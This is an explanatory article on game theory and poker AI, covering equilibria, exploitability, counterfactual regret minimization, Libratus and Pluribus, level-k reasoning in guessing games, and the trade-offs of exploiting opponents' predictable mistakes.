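# What poker AI and guessing-game experiments show about exploiting human reasoning

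## What does it mean to exploit another player's reasoning?

In game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each person's result depends on other people's choices, exploiting an opponent means predicting their mistakes and changing one's own play to profit from them. How much this helps varies widely between games, and two well-known bodies of evidence seem to support opposite conclusions.

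The best poker programs made almost no attempt to exploit their opponents' reasoning. Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Neither program's strategy took account of how its opponents tended to play. Brown and Sandholm (2019), the computer scientists who built both programs, write in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the programs that had earlier surpassed people at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium, a way of playing in which no player can gain by switching strategy, rather than from attempts to find the opponent's weaknesses.

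A contestant who ignores the other players in a guessing game will usually lose. In the p-beauty contest, a common experiment in economics, everybody names a number, typically between 0 and 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to p times the average. If p is two-thirds, a common choice, and the average is 30, the target is 20. The equilibrium answer is zero, but a contestant who gives it finishes behind everybody who guessed anything from 1 to 39.

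People cite both results in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some think a system far more intelligent than humans would predict them much better than they predict each other, and so would outplay them in business, politics or war. Others reply that people can be predicted only to a limited degree, and that extra intelligence would not help much.

### Strategies, equilibria and exploitability

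A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation they might face, so a poker strategy covers every hand and every sequence of bets. A mixed strategy chooses among moves at random with set probabilities. Poker players have reason to randomise because opponents learn to fold to someone who makes large bets only with the best possible hand, and to call someone who bluffs every time. In their paper on Libratus, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* ("heads-up" means two-player), Brown and Sandholm (2017) conclude that, in general, the value of an action depends on how likely the player is to take it.

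A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the strategies the other players are using. In a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose their moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time. Every reply to an opponent who does this earns zero on average, so neither player has a reason to switch.

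Two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses, have a further property that underlies the case for equilibrium play in poker. Jiren Zhu explains it in The Gradient's *Libratus* (2018) using the minmax theorem: the most that one player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does, equals the lowest amount the opponent can hold that player to. This amount is called the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy secures it against any opponent, even one who knows the full strategy, and finding the strategy requires no information about the opponent. The two players don't have to choose the same equilibrium. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a learning algorithm for both chess-like and poker-like games, points out that one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium.

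Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. Write v for the value of the game to a player, and u(x, y) for the player's expected payoff from strategy x when the opponent uses strategy y. Then, in the form that *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) uses,

exploitability of x = v − (the lowest u(x, y) over all possible y).

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) defines exploitability as the difference between what equilibrium play earns and what a given strategy earns against an opponent's best response. This agrees with the definition based on the most damaging reply, because in a zero-sum game the reply that earns the opponent the most also loses the player the most.

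If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, then v is zero. Choosing each move with equal probability scores no worse than zero on average, so its exploitability is 0. Always choosing Rock loses 1 per round to Paper, so its exploitability is 1. A player who chooses Rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each also does worst against Paper, losing half the rounds, winning a quarter and tying a quarter. The average loss is 0.25 per round, so the exploitability is 0.25.

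Exploitability measures how a strategy does in the worst case, which a player may never meet. Always choosing Rock is as exploitable as a strategy can be in this game, yet it still breaks even against the equal mix. Exploitability is also hard to calculate in large games. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on a program that adapts to its opponents, uses Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with a six-card deck. It has only 936 distinguishable situations, so a computer can find exact best responses. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the game Libratus played, has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any computer to visit them all.

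The guarantee also holds only in two-player zero-sum games. Brown and Sandholm observe that when three or more players each work out an equilibrium independently, their combined strategies may not be an equilibrium, so it is unclear that playing one would be wise. In the guessing game, the equilibrium is clear (everyone guesses zero), but zero is a good guess only if the other players guess very low, and it guarantees nothing if they don't.

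### Three sources of advantage

A player can get ahead by calculating their own play better, without considering the opponent's psychology. All players, human or machine, only approximate an equilibrium in full-scale poker, and a player who calculates better leaves smaller weaknesses for others to exploit. Libratus and Pluribus calculated their strategies through self-play, in which a program plays copies of itself and shifts toward whatever would have worked better.

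A player can also profit from mistakes without predicting them. Rock-paper-scissors is a misleading guide to poker in this respect, because playing its three moves equally often earns zero on average against any opponent. But suppose the rules allowed a fourth move that loses to the other three. The equilibrium player would keep mixing rock, paper and scissors as before, and would win a point whenever an opponent tried the fourth move, without knowing when or why that would happen. Poker has many such moves. For example, a player dealt a seven and a two of different suits, by reputation the worst starting hand in two-player hold'em, should fold at once because any other action loses more on average. Near-equilibrium play, which means playing an approximate equilibrium whoever the opponent is, profits from such errors automatically. *Student of Games* calls this perfect defence, since the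 equilibrium player cannot lose on average and wins if the opponent makes a mistake that reduces their own expected winnings.

A poker win rate combines these two kinds of gain. A program may win steadily because it has few weaknesses or because its opponents make many costly errors, and in practice both will contribute. It can gain in either way without a theory of how its opponents think.

Exploiting another player means leaving equilibrium to profit from the mistakes you predict that player will make. This requires a model of how that particular person or crowd will play. Exploitative play can win more than near-equilibrium play. Against someone who always chooses Rock, for example, always choosing Paper wins a point every round, while equilibrium play breaks even on average. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, say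 that deviating from equilibrium can often bring much higher payoffs, and *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* describes equilibrium strategies as overly conservative against opponents of limited rationality.

A player who exploits an opponent can be exploited in turn. Against the player who chooses Rock half the time, the best response is to play Paper in every round. This earns 0.25 per round but has an exploitability of 1, so if the prediction is wrong or the opponent catches on, the player could lose four times the expected gain. Brown and Sandholm gave this risk as the reason Libratus, "to a first approximation", did not try to exploit its opponents.

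In the guessing game, a player gains an advantage only by predicting what others will guess. Better calculation, applied to the game alone, leads to a guess of zero. An equilibrium player profits from other people's mistakes in poker but is hurt by them here, because every high guess moves the target further from zero. A result from either game is therefore evidence about the power of prediction only to the extent that prediction produced the advantage. The victories of Libratus and Pluribus are mostly evidence about calculation and about opponents' errors that benefited the AIs without any effort to induce them.

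### Bounded rationality and Keynes's newspaper competition

Prediction can help a player only if the opponent's mistakes have a pattern. The usual reason to expect a pattern is bounded rationality. People decide with limited attention, memory, time and depth of reasoning, and similar limits produce similar errors.

In their review of experimental economics, *Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010) describe equilibrium as an equilibrium in beliefs. Each player must choose well given what they expect of the others, and those expectations must be correct. Reaching equilibrium by thought alone may require circular reasoning, since my best plan depends on yours and yours depends on mine. The review quotes the game theorist Reinhard Selten, who observed that "boundedly rational strategic reasoning seems to avoid circular concepts" and goes straight to a procedure that yields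 an answer. Crawford and his coauthors read the experiments as showing that people facing an unfamiliar game start from an instinctive reaction and then adjust it in a small number of steps.

The classic description of those steps came long before the experiments, from the economist John Maynard Keynes. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes nearest to the average preference of all the competitors. Picking one's own favourites is naive. Picking the faces that most people find prettiest is still not enough, because the other competitors are trying to anticipate each other too. Keynes wrote that "we have reached the third degree", where people try to anticipate what average opinion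 expects average opinion to be, and he believed that some practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees. He thought the stock market rewarded the same skill, because it makes no sense to pay 25 for a share you believe to be worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months. He also thought professionals could play this game among themselves, without gullible amateurs. He expected an investor who ignores the crowd and buys on honest long-term estimates to work harder and run greater risks than one who tries to guess the crowd's behaviour better than the crowd does.

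Level-k models make Keynes's degrees testable. A level-0 player does not reason about the others and, in many applications, chooses at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on, so Keynes's third degree corresponds roughly to level 2. If p is two-thirds and random level-0 guesses average 50, level 1 guesses about 33 and level 2 about 22. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Crawford and colleagues report that most people are at level 1 or 2, perhaps 3, and that level-0 players are rare or absent and exist mainly in what level-1 players assume about others.

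If people really do stop after one or two steps of reasoning, their departures from equilibrium are systematic, and somebody who knows where they stop can go one step further. Crawford and colleagues say that models of this kind predict behaviour better than equilibrium does in many settings. They also say that the models fall well short of predicting every deviation, and that what remains may have little structure for any equally general model to find. How much prediction could still improve depends on how much of the remaining error follows a pattern that nobody has spotted yet, since a better model could not predict noise.

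### One-shot and repeated games

Someone who plays a game once against strangers has no record of how those strangers play, so they have to predict from general knowledge of how people respond to similar games, or from data on similar people. The one-shot p-beauty contest poses this problem, but it is somewhat easier because the target depends on the average guess. A contestant can be wrong about nearly every individual and still do well if the errors cancel.

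In a repeated game, payoffs add up over the rounds, and players have a record of their opponent's earlier choices. Typical methods, according to *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), count how often the opponent makes each choice and build a model from the frequencies. One algorithm, Deviation-Based Best Response, first plays near equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds while it collects observations. If no clear weakness has emerged by then, it is prudent to stay with equilibrium.

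Detecting an opponent's bias by counting their choices can take many rounds. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. If an opponent shows heads 60% of the time, the matching player can gain an average of 0.2 points per round by always showing heads, but it takes about 100 rounds for that bias to stand two standard errors from an even split. If the opponent shows heads 51% of the time, the gain falls to 0.02 points per round and detection takes about 10,000 rounds. In poker, a player has to detect biases across an enormous number of different situations, often without seeing the opponent's cards even after the hand is over. Brown and Sandholm judged in 2019 that existing methods needed too many samples to compete with human ability outside small games. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information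 Games*, Ganzfried (2025) criticized equilibrium play for wasting the data from repeated encounters, but acknowledged that methods that use the data have so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

The opponent is also learning, and one who notices the exploitation can change strategy at any moment. An opponent can also set a false pattern early and punish whoever responds to it. Even players who do neither tend to make fewer errors with experience. Crawford and colleagues write that when people have had plenty of practice at closely similar games, their play has a strong tendency to converge to equilibrium. By the time a model accurately describes someone's first responses, that person may therefore have stopped playing that way.

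## How did Libratus and Pluribus beat professionals without modelling them?

Libratus and Pluribus worked from the rules of poker instead of learning about their opponents. Each calculated a rough strategy for the whole game before the match, then refined parts of it during play. Neither step used any record of how people play. Libratus also repaired its strategy overnight, which was the only part of either program that drew on the professionals' behaviour.

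In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear on the table over four rounds of betting. Players can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. In the no-limit version they can bet any amount up to all their chips. Two compulsory bets, the small blind and the big blind, start each hand. Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb per hand). If the big blind is $100, a player who wins 100 mbb per hand wins $10 per hand.

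### Shrinking the game

No-limit hold'em is too large to solve directly, so both programs began with an abstraction, a smaller game that keeps most of the real game's strategy.

First, the small game includes only some of the possible bet sizes, because a bet of $101 calls for almost the same reply as a bet of $100. For Libratus, Brown and Sandholm mostly chose simple fractions and multiples of the pot, guided by the sizes that earlier poker programs had used most often. Pluribus considered between one and 14 sizes, depending on the situation.

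The second simplification is to group similar hands. For example, a player would usually bet a king-high flush and a queen-high flush the same way. Libratus treated every hand separately in the first two betting rounds. For the third round it sorted 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, and for the fourth it sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. In a demonstration paper on Libratus, Brown and Sandholm report that abstraction cut the game from 10^161 decision points to about 10^12.

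### Counterfactual regret minimization

Both programs solved their small game with versions of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). An action's regret is how much more it would have earned than the player's actual choice if the other player had still played the same way. The algorithm plays against itself, adds up the regret for each action, and then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

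*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) works through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors. A player chooses rock, meets paper and loses 1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 2, and the regret for rock is 0. In the next round the player picks each move in proportion to its regret, so the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the player picks scissors and the opponent plays rock. The new regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors, and the totals become 1, 3 and 2. The next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

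This would be a poor way to play against someone who knew the rule, because they could do the same calculation to find the most likely move and exploit it. The strategy also changes a lot from one round to the next. But when two copies play each other, these changes cancel out, and the *average* of all the strategies they have used approaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

To prove this, suppose that over many rounds, each copy could have earned at most ε more per round by sticking to the best single strategy in hindsight. Then the best reply to copy 2's average strategy earns at most ε more per round than copy 1 actually earned. Against the best reply to its own average strategy, copy 1 earns at most ε less per round than it actually earned. The value of the game lies between these two limits, which are at most 2ε apart, so neither average strategy has an exploitability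 above 2ε. Exploitability therefore shrinks toward zero as regret per round does.

Poker is harder than rock-paper-scissors because a hand involves a series of decisions, and a player can't see the opponent's cards. Zinkevich and colleagues' contribution was to split the total regret into a separate piece for each information set, which is everything a player knows at the moment of a decision (their own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far). After each simulated hand, the algorithm updates the regret for every action a at information set I:

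new regret(I, a) = old regret(I, a) + w × (value of a − value of the current strategy at I).

The weight w is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to I if the player did everything possible to get there. That "if" is why the regret is called counterfactual. The next strategy at I is then

probability of a = positive regret of a ÷ sum of all positive regrets at I,

or an equal chance for every action if no regret is positive.

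In an invented example, a program faces a bet with a middling hand and currently folds, calls and raises a third of the time each. From this point on, folding earns 0, calling earns 3 and raising earns −3, so the current strategy earns 0 on average. If the weight w is 0.1, the regrets are 0 for folding, 0.3 for calling and −0.3 for raising. Only calling has positive regret, so the program will always call on the next iteration. By then the other copy has learned to bluff less, and calling earns −1, folding still earns 0 and raising earns −2. Compared with calling, folding would have earned 1 more and raising 1 less, so with the same weight the total regrets become 0.1, 0.3 and −0.4. The program will next fold a quarter of the time and call three-quarters of the time. Over billions of hands, these corrections produce the balance of folds, calls and bluffs in the average strategy.

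Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the total regret per iteration falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many iterations. The programs took shortcuts to speed this up. They sampled hands instead of running through every possible deal, and they mostly skipped actions that had done very badly so far. Skipping these actions made Libratus's calculation about three times faster. Early in its training, Pluribus also gave later iterations more weight than earlier ones, because the first iterations were played almost at random and would otherwise have kept distorting the result. After 100 iterations, the first has a weight of 1 in 100 under ordinary CFR and 1 in 5,050 under the weighted version.

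The output is called the blueprint, a complete but coarse plan for the game. Libratus's blueprint took far more computation than Pluribus's. By Brown and Sandholm's count, Libratus used about 25 million core hours in total (a core hour is one processor core running for one hour). Around 6 million of these went on the blueprint, and more than half of the total went on experiments and testing. Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on a single 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. Renting that computing time would have cost about $144.

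A good solution to the small game, or abstraction, can still be a weak strategy in the real game. Zinkevich and colleagues calculated that their early poker strategies were only very slightly exploitable within the abstraction, but warned that they might still have weaknesses against play outside it. A professional can play outside the abstraction by betting an amount it leaves out.

### Solving the rest of the hand during play

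Libratus followed its blueprint early in each hand, where the abstraction was detailed. By the third betting round at the latest, it built a finer version of the rest of the game, called a subgame, and solved it in real time. This version treated every possible hand separately.

Unlike a chess endgame, the end of a poker hand can't be solved without considering the earlier play. Whether a large final bet is likely to be a bluff depends on which hands the bettor would have played this far, and whether those hands were worth playing depends on how much they could earn at the end. A program that solves only the subgame therefore has to assume something about the earlier play. Brown and Sandholm call the obvious assumption, that the opponent has been following the blueprint, unsafe because the opponent can do something else and profit from the program's error.

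Safe subgame solving adds a choice at the start of the subgame. With each possible hand, the opponent can play on or take a fixed payoff equal to the blueprint's estimate of that hand's value. The program then looks for a strategy that makes playing on no more attractive than the payoff. If it succeeds, the opponent gains nothing by steering toward this subgame, whatever they hold and however they play. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates. Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one that could have replaced it in those subgames.

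They tested the idea on simplified versions of poker small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly. The table gives the results in mbb per hand, where lower is better.

| Simplified game | Blueprint only | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round hold'em | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Large two-round hold'em | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three-round hold'em | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

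Unsafe solving did best in the smallest game, but in the larger two-round game it was almost ten times worse than using the blueprint unchanged. Safe solving improved on the blueprint every time. Libratus still used the unsafe method once per hand, when it first reached the third round, because that method often works well in practice. It used the safe method after that.

Libratus also solved the subgame again each time the opponent bet, using the exact size of the bet. In another small test game, rounding unfamiliar bets to the nearest size it had a strategy for left the program exploitable by 1,465 mbb per hand, and solving again reduced this to 119. Libratus also changed all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8% from hand to hand, so that the professionals kept facing new ones.

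The solver did make some use of the opponent's errors. If a player has given away money by playing a hand they should have folded, the program can let that hand do slightly better from then on, as long as the player doesn't recover the full loss. This gives the program more freedom to defend against the hands a sensible player would hold. In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* (2017), Sandholm describes the solver as giving back part of what the opponent has lost through mistakes while remaining as safe as the blueprint. The calculation measures errors against the program's own equilibrium estimates and doesn't require a theory of why a player makes them.

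Matches against another program show how much subgame solving improved Libratus's play. Baby Tartanian8, also built by Brown and Sandholm, had won the leading computer poker competition in 2016. Libratus's blueprint alone lost to it by 8 mbb per hand, with a 95% margin of error of 15, which is close to a tie. With the full subgame solving it used against the professionals, Libratus won by 63 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 28. The opponent was the same in both cases, so the gain came from Libratus calculating its own play more precisely.

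### Pluribus's shorter search

Libratus could solve a subgame all the way to the end of the hand. With six players this takes too long, so Pluribus searched only part of the way ahead and estimated what would happen after that.

For decades, chess programs have looked a number of moves ahead, scored each final position, and chosen the move that leads to the best one. The same procedure can go badly wrong in poker, where no fixed score can be right because the value of a position at the end of the search depends on how the opponent responds to the searcher's whole strategy. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice hidden. Suppose the first player looks one step ahead and assumes that the second will pick each move a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of zero, so the search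 may settle on always playing rock. But a real opponent could switch to always playing paper and win every time.

Pluribus dealt with this by letting every player choose among four ways of finishing the hand once the search reached its limit. One was the blueprint, and the others were versions of it altered to fold more, call more or raise more. An unbalanced plan therefore scored badly in the search. If a plan bluffed too often, for example, a simulated opponent could choose the version that called more, and the bluffs would lose money. The four options were the same against every human opponent, and Pluribus did not try to identify which of them a particular professional resembled.

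Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding before it looked up the action for its actual hand. This kept its bluffs and strong bets in balance. The search took between one and 33 seconds on two processors, and Pluribus played about twice as fast as professionals usually do.

### Libratus's nightly repairs

Libratus's blueprint still had to round unfamiliar bets in the first betting round, and each rounding left a small error that a professional could try to find. After each day's play, the program checked which first-round bet sizes the four professionals had collectively used most and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It selected three of these sizes, calculated equilibrium-style responses to them on a supercomputer, and added those responses to the blueprint by morning.

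Libratus, unusually, used its opponents' bets to find places where its own strategy might be weak. A program that tries to exploit people would search the same bets for their mistakes. Libratus's new responses were meant to hold up against anybody, including players who had never used those bets. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* (2017), Sandholm describes the process as "algorithmically fixing holes in our own strategy".

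Libratus made one small exception. When it calculated a response to a new bet size, it normally included a standard size as well, so that the solution didn't assume the opponent would always use the new one. In some cases it left the standard size out, but only against opponents who chose the new size most of the time. Brown and Sandholm concede that this version was riskier and could even count as exploitative.

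Otherwise the program ignored most of what a human player would want to know. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, a public question-and-answer session, said that Libratus kept no statistics on its opponents and never looked at their cards, even when a hand ended with the cards face up. They had also agreed with the professionals that Libratus would not use the time people took to act, although the professionals could use any timing clues from Libratus.

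### The matches

In January 2017, Libratus played Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, at a casino in Pittsburgh. The four professionals played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days for a prize pool of $200,000. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better he did than the worst performer of the four, so they had a reason to keep trying even when the group was far behind.

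Libratus won 147 mbb per hand and finished ahead of each professional. With a big blind of $100, that is about $14.70 per hand, or $1,766,250 in chips over the match. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that luck alone would produce a win this large about twice in 10,000 matches. The calculation assumes that the hands were independent, which is only roughly right because both sides changed their play during the event.

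The professionals had three weeks to find a weakness in Libratus, and Carnegie Mellon University reports that they studied and planned together throughout the event. They also began to play more aggressively early in the hand. Sandholm thought they were trying to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus solved the game most exactly. They still lost heavily, so Libratus probably had no large weakness that good players could find in that time, though the result doesn't prove this.

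Pluribus played in two formats in 2019. In the first, it sat at a table with five professionals drawn each day from a pool of 13, all of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days, and the professionals shared $50,000 according to their results. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could track how Pluribus and everyone else tended to play. Pluribus won 48 mbb per game, with a standard error of 25. In the second format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 mbb per game, with a standard error of 15. The copies had no information about who they were facing and could not collude.

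These results are much less certain than the Libratus result, even though Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method, AIVAT, to remove much of the luck. If the program is dealt a very strong hand, AIVAT subtracts roughly what such a hand would be expected to win. They tested only whether Pluribus was profitable, and found p-values of 0.028 and 0.014. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the first format runs from about −1 to 97 mbb per game, so Pluribus probably had an edge over the professionals, but the size of that edge is very unclear.

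The results against individuals are weaker still. Elias lost 40 mbb per game with a standard error of 22, and Ferguson lost 25 with a standard error of 20. Facebook AI (2019), whose researchers worked on the program, later added 5,000 hands against Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player no-limit player in the world. He lost 5 mbb per game with a standard error of 10, which is consistent with a tie or even a small advantage for him. With his hands included, the three players' average loss falls to 23 mbb per game.

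Libratus and Pluribus played different games, and six-player hands offer a different range of opportunities to win or lose money. Their results of 147 and 48 therefore don't mean that Libratus was three times as strong.

### Where the profit comes from

If poker worked like plain rock-paper-scissors, where equilibrium play earns nothing from any mistake, Libratus could not have won by playing near equilibrium.

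The version with a fourth move that loses to the other three shows how such a profit adds up. Suppose an opponent uses the fourth move 10% of the time. In those rounds the equilibrium player wins 1. In the other 90% the equilibrium player averages 0, however the opponent divides them among rock, paper and scissors. Without noticing the mistake, the equilibrium player earns

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per round.

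Less obvious mistakes can also lose money. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (2024) describes a game with two kinds of scissors that are identical except that the first beats the second. The equilibrium never uses the second kind. Against the equilibrium's equal mix of rock, paper and the better scissors, the worse scissors wins a third of the time and loses two-thirds, for an average loss of a third of a point. An opponent who plays it 10% of the time loses about 0.03 points per round on average. That player would still win plenty of rounds with the worse scissors and might never realise that it was a bad choice.

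Poker gives people many chances to make errors of this second kind. A slightly loose call will often win the pot, and its average cost shows up only over thousands of hands. Equilibrium play also creates difficult decisions in which such errors are likely. Sandholm and Brown said that people can manage only one or two bet sizes in a given situation, while Libratus could balance ten. They also said that people usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which algorithms found unexpected solutions, these very large bets were not part of top-level human play at the time. The professionals therefore had to respond to bets they had rarely faced. Libratus chose those sizes because they did well in self-play, so any advantage it gained from the professionals'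 discomfort was incidental.

People also find it hard to randomise. Elias told Facebook AI that Pluribus's main strength was its use of mixed strategies. Human players try to do the same, he said, but most cannot do it consistently and truly at random. Self-play also led Pluribus to depart from some conventional wisdom. It often made "donk bets", which means opening the betting in a new round after only calling in the previous one, and which many players regard as a mistake. Its play did match conventional wisdom on limping, which means just matching the big blind at the start of a hand. Pluribus tried this early in training and then dropped it for every position except the small blind.

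The win rate also implies that the professionals' play was exploitable by at least 147 mbb per hand on average, allowing for sampling error, because two-player poker has a value of zero when the players take turns in each position. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, a full big blind half the time and half a big blind the rest, so the best specialists were losing about a fifth as much as someone who never contested a pot. A program that could predict them perfectly would have won at least 147, but the match doesn't show how much more. Nor does it show how exploitable Libratus was, since the professionals may have missed its worst weaknesses.

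### What is lost with more than two players

Libratus approximated an equilibrium, which in principle is the right target in a two-player game. This justification doesn't extend to Pluribus, because with three or more players CFR may not converge to an equilibrium, and even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose. In the Lemonade Stand Game, for example, players try to stand far apart on a ring, but they can end up close together if each follows a different equilibrium. Two opponents may also hurt a third player through how they respond to each other, even if neither intends to.

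CFR still has two weaker guarantees. Its average result over training matches that of the best single strategy in hindsight, and it learns to avoid moves that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Neither guarantee makes Pluribus unbeatable, so Brown and Sandholm set the practical goal of beating elite professionals consistently. The evidence for Pluribus's strength is therefore the 20,000 hands in the original two experiments and the later 5,000 against Loeliger.

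Poker may also suit this approach unusually well. Players have little chance to communicate or form alliances, and the rules forbid collusion. Facebook AI acknowledged that self-play can fail even in very simple games where players have to coordinate.

A lack of guarantees can matter in two-player games too. Brown and Sandholm write that programs trained by self-play beat top players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II at first, but lost once people had more experience against them. They suggest this may be because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. Dota 2 has five players on each side, but it counts as a two-player game here because each team shares a single goal.

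### Equilibrium-style programs in 2025 and 2026

The methods behind Libratus work best when there is little hidden information. Hold'em has only 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, few enough for a program to consider each one. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. Top human players remained better than Stratego programs for years, despite research efforts costing millions of dollars.

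That changed with Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. They played over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. He knew the program would not adapt to him, and he was free to look for weaknesses and keep targeting any he found. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the 2025 world championship. Training it cost a few thousand dollars.

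Ataraxos learned through self-play, like the poker programs, but with a neural network in place of a table of regrets. The main difficulty is that two copies learning from each other can cycle through the same strategies, as if one kept switching to paper to beat rock while the other moved on to scissors. Sokota and colleagues controlled this by making large changes to the strategy early in training and smaller ones later, while matching them to a penalty that discouraged extreme strategies. During a game, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned to do this entirely from games between copies of Ataraxos, so it contained no information about how Niemeijer or any other person tends to set up the board.

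Self-play has also worked in a faster game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for an online strategy game in which players capture territory they can only partly see. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

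## How much more can a program win by exploiting its opponents, and what does it risk?

An equilibrium strategy gains from an opponent's outright mistakes, but not from habits that lose nothing against it. A program that predicts those habits can win more. The extra winnings depend mostly on how badly the opponent plays. Most measurements of them come from programs playing other programs.

### A worked example

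Against the earlier opponent, who plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, always playing paper wins 0.25 points per round on average, while playing all three moves equally often wins nothing. But always playing paper loses a full point per round if the opponent switches to always playing scissors.

A more cautious player could play paper with probability e and use the equal mix the rest of the time. This earns 0.25e against the biased opponent and loses e in the worst case, so the player still risks four times the expected gain.

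Dropping scissors altogether works better, because scissors loses 0.25 per round against this opponent, while rock breaks even. A player who chooses rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds of the time earns 0.167 per round, or two-thirds of what always choosing paper would earn. The player can lose at most 0.333 per round, a third of the maximum loss from always choosing paper.

| Strategy | Average against the biased opponent | Worst case | Share of rounds the opponent can switch to scissors before it loses money |
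|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0 | 0 | No limit |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | −0.333 | 33% |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 | 20% |

The last column comes from assuming that the opponent switches to scissors in a share q of rounds and keeps the old bias in the rest. Always playing paper then earns 0.25(1 − q) − q per round, which falls to zero when q is 0.2.

The player also has to notice the bias. Over 32 rounds, an unbiased opponent's share of rocks has a standard error of about 0.083, so 16 rocks, or half the rounds, would be two standard errors above the expected third. A player who sticks to the equal mix while waiting for that much evidence gives up about 8 points.

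Rock-paper-scissors makes detection easy because every round poses the same decision and both players see the result. Situations in poker repeat much less often. Johanson (2007), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, a talk on the University of Alberta's poker programs, counts about 3 × 10^14 distinguishable situations in two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. Apart from decisions near the start of a hand, few of these would come up 32 times even in a match as long as Libratus's. A program therefore has to group similar situations and assume that someone who calls too often in one also does so in the others.

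### Opponent modelling from a prior

A program can start with a prior, which is a guess about the opponent made before seeing any of their play, and update it as evidence comes in. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a standard method. The player starts with an imaginary count for each action, adds one whenever the opponent takes that action, and estimates

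probability of an action = its count ÷ the total of all counts.

For example, a player might start with imaginary counts of 10 rocks, 10 papers and 10 scissors. After seeing the opponent play 16 rocks, 8 papers and 8 scissors, the player estimates the probability of rock as 26/62, or 42%, and of paper and scissors as 29% each. The player then chooses the strategy x that maximises u(x, m), the expected payoff against the estimated strategy m.

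The same evidence also fits many other strategies, but the player can simply respond to the average of all the possible strategies, weighted by how likely each one is. Ganzfried and Sun prove that a strategy has the same expected payoff against this average as against the whole range of possible opponents, because expected payoff changes in proportion to the probabilities in the opponent's strategy.

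The prior makes the estimate more cautious without making the response more cautious. Always playing paper is the best response whether the opponent plays rock 42% of the time or plays rock 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each. A tiny suspected bias can therefore move the player from the equal mix to the most exploitable strategy in the game.

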